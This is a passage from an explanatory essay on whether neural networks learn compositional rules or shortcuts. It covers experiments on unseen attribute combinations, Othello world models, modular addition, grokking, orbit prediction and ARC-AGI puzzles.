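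Uselis and colleagues then added more pictures of the same combinations, going from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the sets and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80%.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiment used k = 1. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a network can name the shape in every training picture from its colour. Quadrupling the number of pictures adds no evidence against this shortcut. The experiment shows that a network's implicit bias doesn't make up for the missing evidence, but it isn't a fair test of what more data could do when the data contain some of that evidence.

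In their other, more informative experiments, greater diversity in the training data improved accuracy on unseen combinations. Accuracy rose when they increased the number of values, with each value appearing in all combinations but one, even though the total number of pictures stayed the same. It also rose when they kept the number of values fixed and increased k.

Ordinary large data sets have less of this diversity than their size suggests. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most of the possible pairs never occurred, and even ordinary ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

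### Codes that add up

To find out why diversity helped, Uselis and colleagues examined the trained networks' internal activity. Before a network answers, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, which we can call the picture's code. They trained a small model, called a probe, to recover a given fact from these codes. Unlike the network, the probe was trained on examples of every combination.

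They describe three phases. These are levels of diversity in the training data, and a single network doesn't pass through them as it trains.

- Below about 10% of the combinations, the networks learned shortcuts. Even the probe recovered the concepts less than 80% of the time, and the networks' own answers on unseen combinations were no better than chance.
- Between about 25% and 75%, the probe recovered the concepts perfectly, but the networks scored only 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. The codes contained the right information in a form that the networks' final layer couldn't use for new cases.
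- Above about 75%, the networks scored over 90% on unseen combinations in most of the image sets, and their codes had become close to additive.

In an additive code, each value contributes its own list of numbers, and the code for a picture is the sum of the contributions. Suppose red contributes (2, 1), blue (5, 0), circle (1, 3) and square (0, 7). A red circle then has the code (3, 4), a blue circle (6, 3) and a red square (2, 8). These three are enough to work out the code for a blue square:

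blue circle + red square − red circle = (6, 3) + (2, 8) − (3, 4) = (5, 7)

This is the same result we get by adding blue and square directly. The step that replaces red with blue takes a red circle to a blue circle and a red square to a blue square. Neither number in the code stands for colour alone or shape alone, so a code can be additive without having one number per factor, the form that Locatello and colleagues studied.

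Uselis and colleagues proved that once a code is additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. Take three colours and three shapes, and suppose the training data contain red circles, red squares, blue squares, blue triangles, green triangles and green circles. We fit a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, so that it gives 1 for red pictures and 0 for the rest. No red triangle appeared in training, but its code is

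red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle

A linear readout of this sum equals the same sum of readouts, 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which correctly indicates red. For the unseen blue circle, the sum is blue square − red square + red circle, and the readout is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Larger grids need longer sums, but the method works as long as the training combinations link all the values in one chain. The codes must also vary in 2n − 1 independent directions for a suitable readout to exist.

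With ten colours and ten shapes, two combinations per value come to 20 out of 100. The proof shows that this is enough for a network to generalise if its code is already additive, but the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch needed more than about 75 combinations before their codes became additive.

Pretraining could meet that requirement in advance. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and versions of DINO, which learned from images without labels. Using two combinations for each concept value, such as a particular colour, they estimated what that value contributes to a model's internal representation. They then classified new pictures by assuming that these contributions add up. In every set of images, the best model scored more than 90% on at least one concept, but no model was perfect overall. CLIP was strongest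 on colour and DINOv2 on shape. The pretrained models also did better than networks trained from scratch, and still improved with more varied combinations. Large-scale pretraining had therefore produced a partly additive representation without any explicit constraint for combining concepts.

### Plain networks that improve with scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using even plainer networks made of fully connected layers with no convolution.

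Their training data come from M modules, each a table of weights. To make a task, they choose up to K modules, multiply each by a strength, and add them up. The sum gives the weights of a small network. The learner receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output as the small network. At test time it gets combinations of modules that it never trained on.

The number of possible tasks grows very quickly. There are 906,192 ways to choose 6 modules out of 32, before counting the different strengths. Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9% of the tasks and found that networks performed better on these as the number of possible tasks grew. The networks also needed more training tasks, but that number grew more slowly than the total.

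With 16 modules, combined 3 at a time, large enough networks achieved an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks. R² is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. Networks scored about as well whether the task was described by a list of modules, a sentence such as "use module A and module B", or just a few examples, although some of these forms required a larger network.

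Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise their training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues explain this by the networks' preference for simple functions. Memorising every task takes a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of modules, but they proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number that grows only linearly. The general solution therefore becomes far simpler than the memorised one as modules are added. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that gradient descent will find the general solution.

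The choice of training tasks also mattered. Performance suffered when a module never appeared in training, when it appeared only rarely, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. In the last case, different sets of modules can produce the same training data, so no learner can be sure of getting the held-out tasks right. SCAN's "jump" test has a similar flaw. "Jump" never appears with any other word in training, so nothing in the data rules out a language in which "twice" works differently for jumping. People assume that it works the same way because of their own bias, as they did with the lamp.

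Redhardt and colleagues called an earlier version of their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later title says "can lead", which is more accurate. By scaling data they mean adding tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call adding combinations, so the two papers agree much more than you would expect from their titles. Both also found similar structure inside the networks. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe could identify which modules a task used when the network handled held-out tasks well, but did badly when the network did. This was true even of networks that received the list of modules directly, because the ones that failed had lost that information by their deeper layers.

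The same pattern appeared in four image generators given prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a probe could read from their internal activity. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the finding isn't limited to artificial tasks.

### Transformations on a grid

The results in *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) are harder for believers in scale to explain. The network receives a small grid of coloured objects, much like those in the ARC-AGI puzzles, and a code that names a sequence of transformations. It has to draw the resulting grid. In one experiment, it trains on moving objects up by one square, rotating them and mirroring them, both singly and in every pair except moving up combined with rotating. It is then tested on that pair.

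All of the models failed. A transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, and learns how many times to do so, was right on 81% of new grids with familiar sequences and 0.1% of those with the missing pair. A transformer with extra information about objects and positions scored 59.8% and 0%. Both designs include structure that should suit the task, so explicit constraints weren't enough for these networks to succeed either. One wrong square makes the whole answer wrong, but the networks also got most of the squares belonging to objects wrong. They often carried out a sequence from training instead of the one requested, which accounted for 73% of the answers in one run.

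Accuracy on the missing pair stayed near zero when Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues increased the training set from 100,000 to a million examples, and when they separately increased the model size from 1 million to 5 million and 25 million parameters. They attribute the failure to a "structural inability of the architecture".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, as a comparison of the experiments shows:

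| Experiment | Parts to combine | How they combine | What the researchers increased | Effect on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues | Values of two concepts | Side by side in one picture | Pictures of the same combinations | Little |
| Uselis and colleagues | Values of two concepts | Side by side in one picture | Values and combinations | Large gain |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Up to 32 modules | Weighted sum | Tasks and network size | Large gain |
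| Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues | 3 transformations | One after another | Examples and network size | None |

COGITAO has 28 transformations, but each of these experiments used only three. That leaves fewer than a dozen sequences to learn, and a network can easily learn each one separately. Training on a million examples of these sequences adds no new combinations. In Redhardt and colleagues' terms, the general solution hasn't become much simpler than the memorised one.

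*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a study of robots that learn to follow commands, supports this explanation. Each command combined a verb, an adjective and a noun, and the robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, they trained on 60 of 180 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of those they hadn't learned. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, they trained on 16 of 48 and succeeded on 29%. The experiment can't separate the effect of more words from that of more commands, but both are kinds of diversity.

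The way the parts combine probably matters too. To move an object and then rotate it, a network has to compute an intermediate result and apply the next step to it, whereas a weighted sum needs no intermediate result. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used only movements, whose effects add up, accuracy on the missing pair rose to between 30% and 51%. It would be useful to train on several hundred of the 784 ordered pairs that 28 transformations allow, then test the network on the rest. If it failed, the case against the architecture would be much stronger.

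Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave similar puzzles to large language models, with five worked examples in each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 when the examples included the requested sequence and 14 of 50 when they included only its parts in other combinations. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4. Much stronger models have come out since, and nobody outside the companies knows which combinations were in these two models' pretraining data, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with networks trained from scratch. Still, it shows that a general-purpose model could sometimes produce a combination that the specially trained networks almost never produced.

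### Separate paths for separate attributes

If varied data are scarce, designers can try to get the same effect from the architecture. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image datasets to see which designs generalize best to unseen combinations.

They first showed that the difficulty depends on how much a test picture differs from the training data. If the test picture shows a small blue cube, an easy version of the test includes small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes in training, so that any two of the three attributes have appeared together. In the hardest version, the closest training pictures may share only one attribute with the test picture. On two of the image sets, most models were almost perfect on the easier versions but struggled on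 the hardest one. These models had apparently learned some pairs of attributes as single units. No model properly handled attribute values it had never seen.

Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall result. Pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, which seems to contradict Uselis and colleagues. But Camposampiero and colleagues retrained the pretrained models on the new task, whereas Uselis and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The pretrained models also differed, so we can't tell from these two results whether pretraining helps in general.

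The most successful designs gave each attribute its own complete network. A network that learns only about shape has less opportunity to mix shape up with colour. However, using separate networks increased the number of weights by 300 to 600%. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer and final readout for each attribute but share everything in between. The first layer for shape, for example, changes only in response to mistakes about shape.

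This adds between 6.4% and 16% more weights, and it raised accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of 23 percentage points over an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. Accuracy rose from 25% to 54% on CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple 3D objects, and from 34% to 44% on pictures of cars. The structure helped, but a large part of the problem remained unsolved.

The design also requires someone to list the attributes and label every training picture with them. That is practical for cubes and balls but much harder for photographs of ordinary scenes, where the attributes aren't obvious. The training data always left out about 60% of the pairs of attribute values, which is only moderate diversity by the standards of Uselis and colleagues. These experiments therefore show that structure helps when combinations are missing, but not how much it would help if most of them were present.

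### Learning the bias from a stream of tasks

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They kept a standard transformer but changed what they trained it on.

In ordinary training on SCAN, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can store its meaning in the weights. Lake and Baroni instead gave the transformer a long series of short exercises, each with its own miniature language. An exercise might give a few examples in which "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a green dot and "dax fep" means three red dots. The transformer would then have to translate "wif fep" as three green dots. In the next exercise, the same words might have different meanings.

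The meaning of "dax" changes between exercises, so remembering that it means red doesn't help. Training therefore adjusts the weights towards a procedure that helps in every exercise, which is to read the examples, work out what each word contributes and apply that to the new phrase. This is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. After enough exercises, the transformer could combine words whose meanings were new to it, and its answers were similar to those of human volunteers. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues count the method among those that do well on SCAN, and note that other researchers have since applied it to grid puzzles. But it still failed on SCAN's longer sequences, a kind of generalisation that the exercises hadn't covered.

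This shows that a general-purpose network can hold the kind of rule Marcus doubted it could learn, one with slots that new words can fill. Nobody designed a part of the transformer for that purpose. It's less clear that the network learned this without an explicit constraint. Lake and Baroni wrote a program that generated thousands of exercises to reward a particular bias they wanted. That bias is an explicit constraint, even though they put it in the data rather than the architecture. Goyal and Bengio called built-in structure "training data in disguise", and these exercises are close to the reverse, since they use training data to supply the structure.

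Ordinary data already contains some exercises of this kind. A textbook defines a new term and then uses it in new sentences, and a computer program defines a function and then calls it alongside others. A language model that learned to combine new terms from such material would have acquired the bias without anyone designing the lessons. Lake and Baroni's experiment makes this more credible, but it can't show how much of the skill a model gets this way, because their exercises were far more regular than ordinary text.

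## Do networks learn the rules behind their data or shortcuts that fit it?

A network can answer correctly by learning either the rule behind its data or a shortcut that fits it. To tell which it has learned, researchers look inside the trained network or train it on something new. They have found rules in some networks, shortcuts in others, and sometimes both in the same one.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from metal markers on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this case in a 2020 review that grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning".

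*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects signs of something similar in much larger models. In three tries out of three, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed when the list contained words instead. These results come from a few prompts on old models, and newer models tend not to make such errors. But a model that counts geese correctly may have learned either one procedure for adding or just more patterns for more animals.

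### Reading and changing a network's activity

Suppose two numbers inside a game-playing network are currently 3 and 1. A researcher trains a probe on many positions and finds that the first number minus the second is positive when a certain square holds a black disc and negative when it holds a white one. Here the difference is 2, so the probe indicates black. A probe like this, which only takes a weighted sum, is called a linear probe.

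The probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The activity might reveal a chair's colour even if the network doesn't use colour to name the object. Some of Uselis and colleagues' networks, for example, misnamed new combinations of concepts even though a probe could read those concepts perfectly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises another concern about probes. A nonlinear probe has a layer of its own, so it might compute the board from traces of past moves even if the network never did.

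An intervention is a stronger test. The researcher changes the numbers from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, so that the probe now indicates white, and lets the network finish its computation. If the network's moves change to fit a white disc, those numbers affect its behaviour as the probe suggested. Researchers also use probes and interventions to look for plans inside networks.

### A board inside a network

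The best-known case concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of the squares played, with no description of the board or the rules.

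In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't start with it. On games that did start with that move, the new network's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it couldn't simply have memorised sequences.

They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, whereas the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong about 25% of the time, so the probes probably weren't computing the board by themselves.

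*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move, so no single weighted sum can identify black discs on every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" labels were up to 99.6% accurate.

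Their intervention was a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the network's activity, p is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the change. They changed one square in each of 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already used a more complicated intervention to produce boards that no legal game could reach, and the network's predictions suited those boards too. This is hard to explain if the network had learned only which moves tend to follow which.

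*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven other models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they had learned the board.

But the network doesn't seem to apply the rules the way a person would. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Later in the game there are fewer empty squares and more of them are legal moves, so simpler patterns may be enough to predict them. Changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and some shortcuts. A person would learn one rule for updating the board and use it for every row. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found many narrow rules in the network instead, such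 as one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

### Addition on a clock

Researchers have found a more general rule in a simpler task. In clock arithmetic, or modular addition, numbers start again after a fixed point, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 7 = 4. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on sums of this kind with 113 numbers instead of 12, and worked out its algorithm in a separate 2023 paper. For 9 + 7 on an ordinary clock, it would go like this:

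1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. Add the angles using two formulas from school trigonometry:
   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5
   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
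   These belong to an angle of 120°. The full turn has dropped out without any extra step.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 120°. The number 4 is at 120°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours, 3 and 5, score 0.87.

That lead is narrow, and it would be far narrower with 113 numbers, so the network uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a second clock, where each hour is 150 degrees, 3 and 5 score −0.87. If we add the scores from both clocks, 4 has a total of 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for 2 and 6.

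This procedure works for every pair of numbers, including those not in the training data, but networks don't learn it straight away. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a related task, division with 97 numbers. It got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the held-out problems right. It reached 99% on those at about 79,000 steps, with no new data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Regular patterns had been forming inside the network long before the sudden jump in accuracy.

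Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and makes grokking happen sooner. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that rewarded the transformer for activity that was easy to compress. In the fastest version, the transformer typically needed about a twelfth as many steps to grok as with weight decay alone. The designers added this bias deliberately, but it contains no knowledge of arithmetic. It is close to the soft preference for simplicity that Wilson recommends.

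### Variables in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general kind of rule in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it groups of three random words that followed a pattern, such as "dog cat dog" (ABA) or "dog cat cat" (ABB). After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time. Because the words were random, it couldn't rely on which words usually go together. Marcus had used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that people learn rules with variables.

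Yang and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. They describe three stages. Heads in early layers compare the words and mark each by its role, for instance as a repeat of the first word. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of roles, and heads in late layers look up the word that fills the predicted role.

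The main intervention by Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts, shortened here to one example each. The next word should be "pen" in both "dog cat dog, pen cup", where the first word repeats, and "cat dog dog, cup pen", where the second word repeats. They copied the activity of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carried the word itself, the answer would stay "pen". If it carried the word's role, the answer should move towards "cup", and for a small number of heads it did.

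When the researchers switched off the most important heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until nearly all the heads were switched off.

This is a form of the variable binding that Shanahan and Mitchell found missing in 2022, and nobody designed a part of Llama to do it. Yang and colleagues point out that attention may help, because it compares items separately from retrieving their contents. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the heads still carry some information about the particular words. The task is also very simple, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's other reasoning works this way.

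### Carrying a grammar over to new words

An intervention can show that a network uses a representation in a task it already does. It doesn't show that the network would use it to learn something else. An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, designed a test of this kind of transfer, with three tasks in which a model translates sentences into a formal notation:

- Task A teaches a grammar using one set of words.
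- Task B uses the same grammar with different words. Its training examples are too limited to teach the whole grammar, since they nest clauses at most twice, while its test sentences nest them up to 12 times.
- Task C uses the same words and input sentences as A, but reverses the word order in the rules for the output.

If a model learns the grammar from A, it should do better on B. Training on C controls for other benefits of extra practice. An and colleagues tested two early language models, T5 and GPT-2, each with its usual pretraining and with random starting weights. The table shows the percentage of B's test sentences that each model translated perfectly.

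| Model | Trained on B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5, random weights | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The pretrained models applied much of the grammar to new words. The grammar resembles English, so pretraining may have made it easier to learn. But C gave almost no benefit, even though its input sentences follow the same English-like grammar, so the models must have learned something from A about how inputs map onto outputs.

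Without pretraining, the models still scored more than 98% on new examples of task A, but almost none of what they learned helped with task B. An ordinary test on task A would not have shown how they differed from the pretrained models. This fits the idea that pretraining can give a network representations in which a useful rule has a short description.

T5 also learned in two stages. An and colleagues saved copies of it during training on A and tested how well each then learned B. The benefit for B lagged about 48,000 training steps behind performance on A. Increasing the number of examples of A from about 300 to 3,400 added about 50 percentage points on B, but increasing it further to 680,000 added only about 5.

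### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar kind of test with planets, and the network did much worse. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the planets' positions at regular intervals. The model predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law.

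The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

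A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so arguably no learner could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their approach to Othello. After fine-tuning on a few examples, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They conclude that the networks had learned just enough of the board to predict moves. But their results also include clear signs of transfer. A transformer trained to tell which colour had more discs was right 95.6% of the time if it had first trained on Othello moves and 75.4% if it hadn't.

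In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treating each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, so it had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. A linear probe showed that it had only partly done so. In a simpler task, doubling the number of intervals increased the data needed for an equally good map to about 2.2 times the original amount.

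Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the networks more robust. These networks learned ellipses. When they could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

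Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 0 to 3 in one time step. With no force it would reach 6 in the next step, but if gravity pulls it back by 1, it reaches 5. A network given only the last two positions has to compute the pull, whereas one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend it. The ellipse also gave more accurate predictions, so training did not favor learning the force when the network had more positions.

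An ellipse is a correct and fairly general rule for planets, so it isn't a shortcut like the hospital marker, but it applies less widely than Newton's law. The network learned forces only with an explicit constraint, although a much weaker one than building in the law. Liu and colleagues probed the network but didn't intervene on it, so their evidence doesn't show how the network uses the force.

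### Tangled networks and tidy ones

Kumar and colleagues argue that a network can produce perfect outputs and still have a poor representation. Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 variations at a time. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

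In such a network, each unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture. In the Picbreeder network, most of these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and changing certain single weights had sensible effects, such as opening the mouth wider. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull depended on separate, untidy patterns until the last layer, and changing any weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

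They suspect that large models have the same problem. But the skull picture is weak evidence for that, because the training data covered the whole picture and the network had nothing left to generalise to. They acknowledge that training on many different skulls might have produced a more unified representation.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found much tidier representations in networks trained with gradient descent. They combined five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols, so nothing in the data directly showed that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers ended up using about 10, and larger ones with room for all 242 gave similar results. Even when the processes interacted in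 ways that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks started by tracking them separately.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units in one open language model have one main job, if we count positive and negative activity separately. This is some evidence against entanglement, but not against fracture, since two units with clear jobs could still duplicate the same knowledge.

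### Do large models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that separately trained models represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, because they are all learning about the same reality. If there were many equally good ways to represent it, we would expect the models to differ. To compare two models, the researchers checked whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. If a vision model puts cats nearest to dogs and foxes, and a language model puts them nearest to dogs and wolves, the models share one of two neighbors and score 0.5. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

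In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence that different text models arrange their internal vectors similarly. The researchers worked out how to translate one model's vectors into another's without any matching pairs of examples, which would be very difficult if the arrangements weren't similar. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity between models tend to rise with model size, even by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were neighbours.

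The hypothesis therefore seems partly right. But agreement between models isn't evidence that they have learned the right rules, because models trained on similar data could have learned the same shortcuts.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much of the world the training data covers. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on about 112,000 championship games, which were less varied than random games because good players avoid most legal moves. The network made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and even the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong.

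Training time matters too. If Sheppard and colleagues had stopped at 50,000 steps, they would have concluded that their transformer could only memorise. But more time isn't always enough. Vafa and colleagues' network went through its 20 billion pieces of training data 25 times without finding the force. Once it could predict the orbits another way, nothing in its task rewarded it for finding the force.

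Whether a network appears to have learned a general rule can depend on the test. Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise coloured shapes in one half of a grid. When they moved the same shapes to the other half, the networks did no better than chance. The inputs from that half had always been zero, so training had never adjusted their weights. The researchers then trained the networks on the whole grid, and some labelled the shapes in the new half perfectly within 100,000 trials, compared with at least 600,000 for networks that started from scratch. The pretrained networks had learned something general about shapes but had no way to connect it to the new positions, a problem that convolution would have solved.

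Much of the dispute over Othello is about what counts as a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers usually say that a network has a world model if the hidden state, such as the board, can be reconstructed from the network's activity. The Othello network meets that standard, and the interventions show that it also uses this information. Vafa and colleagues further require that the board guide whatever the network learns next, and the results on that requirement are mixed.

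In the orbit studies, the training task seems to affect the result more than the test does. Liu and colleagues' networks learned ellipses or forces, depending on which was useful given their inputs. Fine-tuning both kinds of network on Vafa and colleagues' force tasks would show whether the kind that represents forces can also use them for new tasks.

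## Can large models work out puzzles built to be new?

Researchers know exactly what their Othello and planet networks trained on, but not what large commercial models trained on, because the companies keep most of their pretraining data secret. They can instead give these models problems that nobody had written before, such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Early language models solved almost none of them, but by December 2026 the best systems were solving most of the puzzles in all three versions. Researchers still disagree about how much of this success comes from practice on similar puzzles and from the software around the models.

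### Skill and how a learner acquires it

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played 50 games and the other 50,000. The first has learned much more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. By this definition, a model gets help from built-in object slots and also from a million extra training pictures.

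His puzzles are designed to limit both. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Each puzzle also has its own rule, shown in only a few examples. Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style. People see coloured squares, while models usually receive a digit for each colour, with 0 for the background.

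```
Example 1               Example 2                  Test
1 1 1 0     1 1 1 0     5 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0    0 4 4 4
1 0 1 0     1 2 1 0     0 3 3 3 3     0 3 3 3 3    0 4 0 4
1 1 1 0 ->  1 1 1 0     0 3 0 0 3 ->  0 3 5 5 3    0 4 4 4 ->  ?
0 0 0 2     0 0 0 0     0 3 3 3 3     0 3 3 3 3    6 0 0 0
```

In the first example, the 1s form a ring and the 2 seems to move into the hole. In the second, the hole has two cells and the 5 fills both. So the rule is to fill the hole with the loose cell's colour and remove that cell. In the test, the middle of the ring becomes 6 and the 6 in the corner disappears. The solver has to see the ring as one object, notice what is inside it, and apply the rule to a loose colour that neither example used.

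As with the lamp, countless other rules fit the two examples. The intended rule is the one people find natural. ARC-AGI therefore tests whether a model's inductive bias resembles ours, as well as whether it can handle something new.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Its first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). (Chollet and Mike Knoop set up this nonprofit, usually called ARC Prize, in 2024 to run the tests and competitions.) The winning program relied on search and built-in knowledge. It tried combinations of grid operations from a library its developer had written until one turned the example inputs into their outputs.

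GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles that year. Four years later, after much scaling, GPT-4o solved 5%, according to figures from Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). This was strong evidence that more pretraining alone would not be enough.

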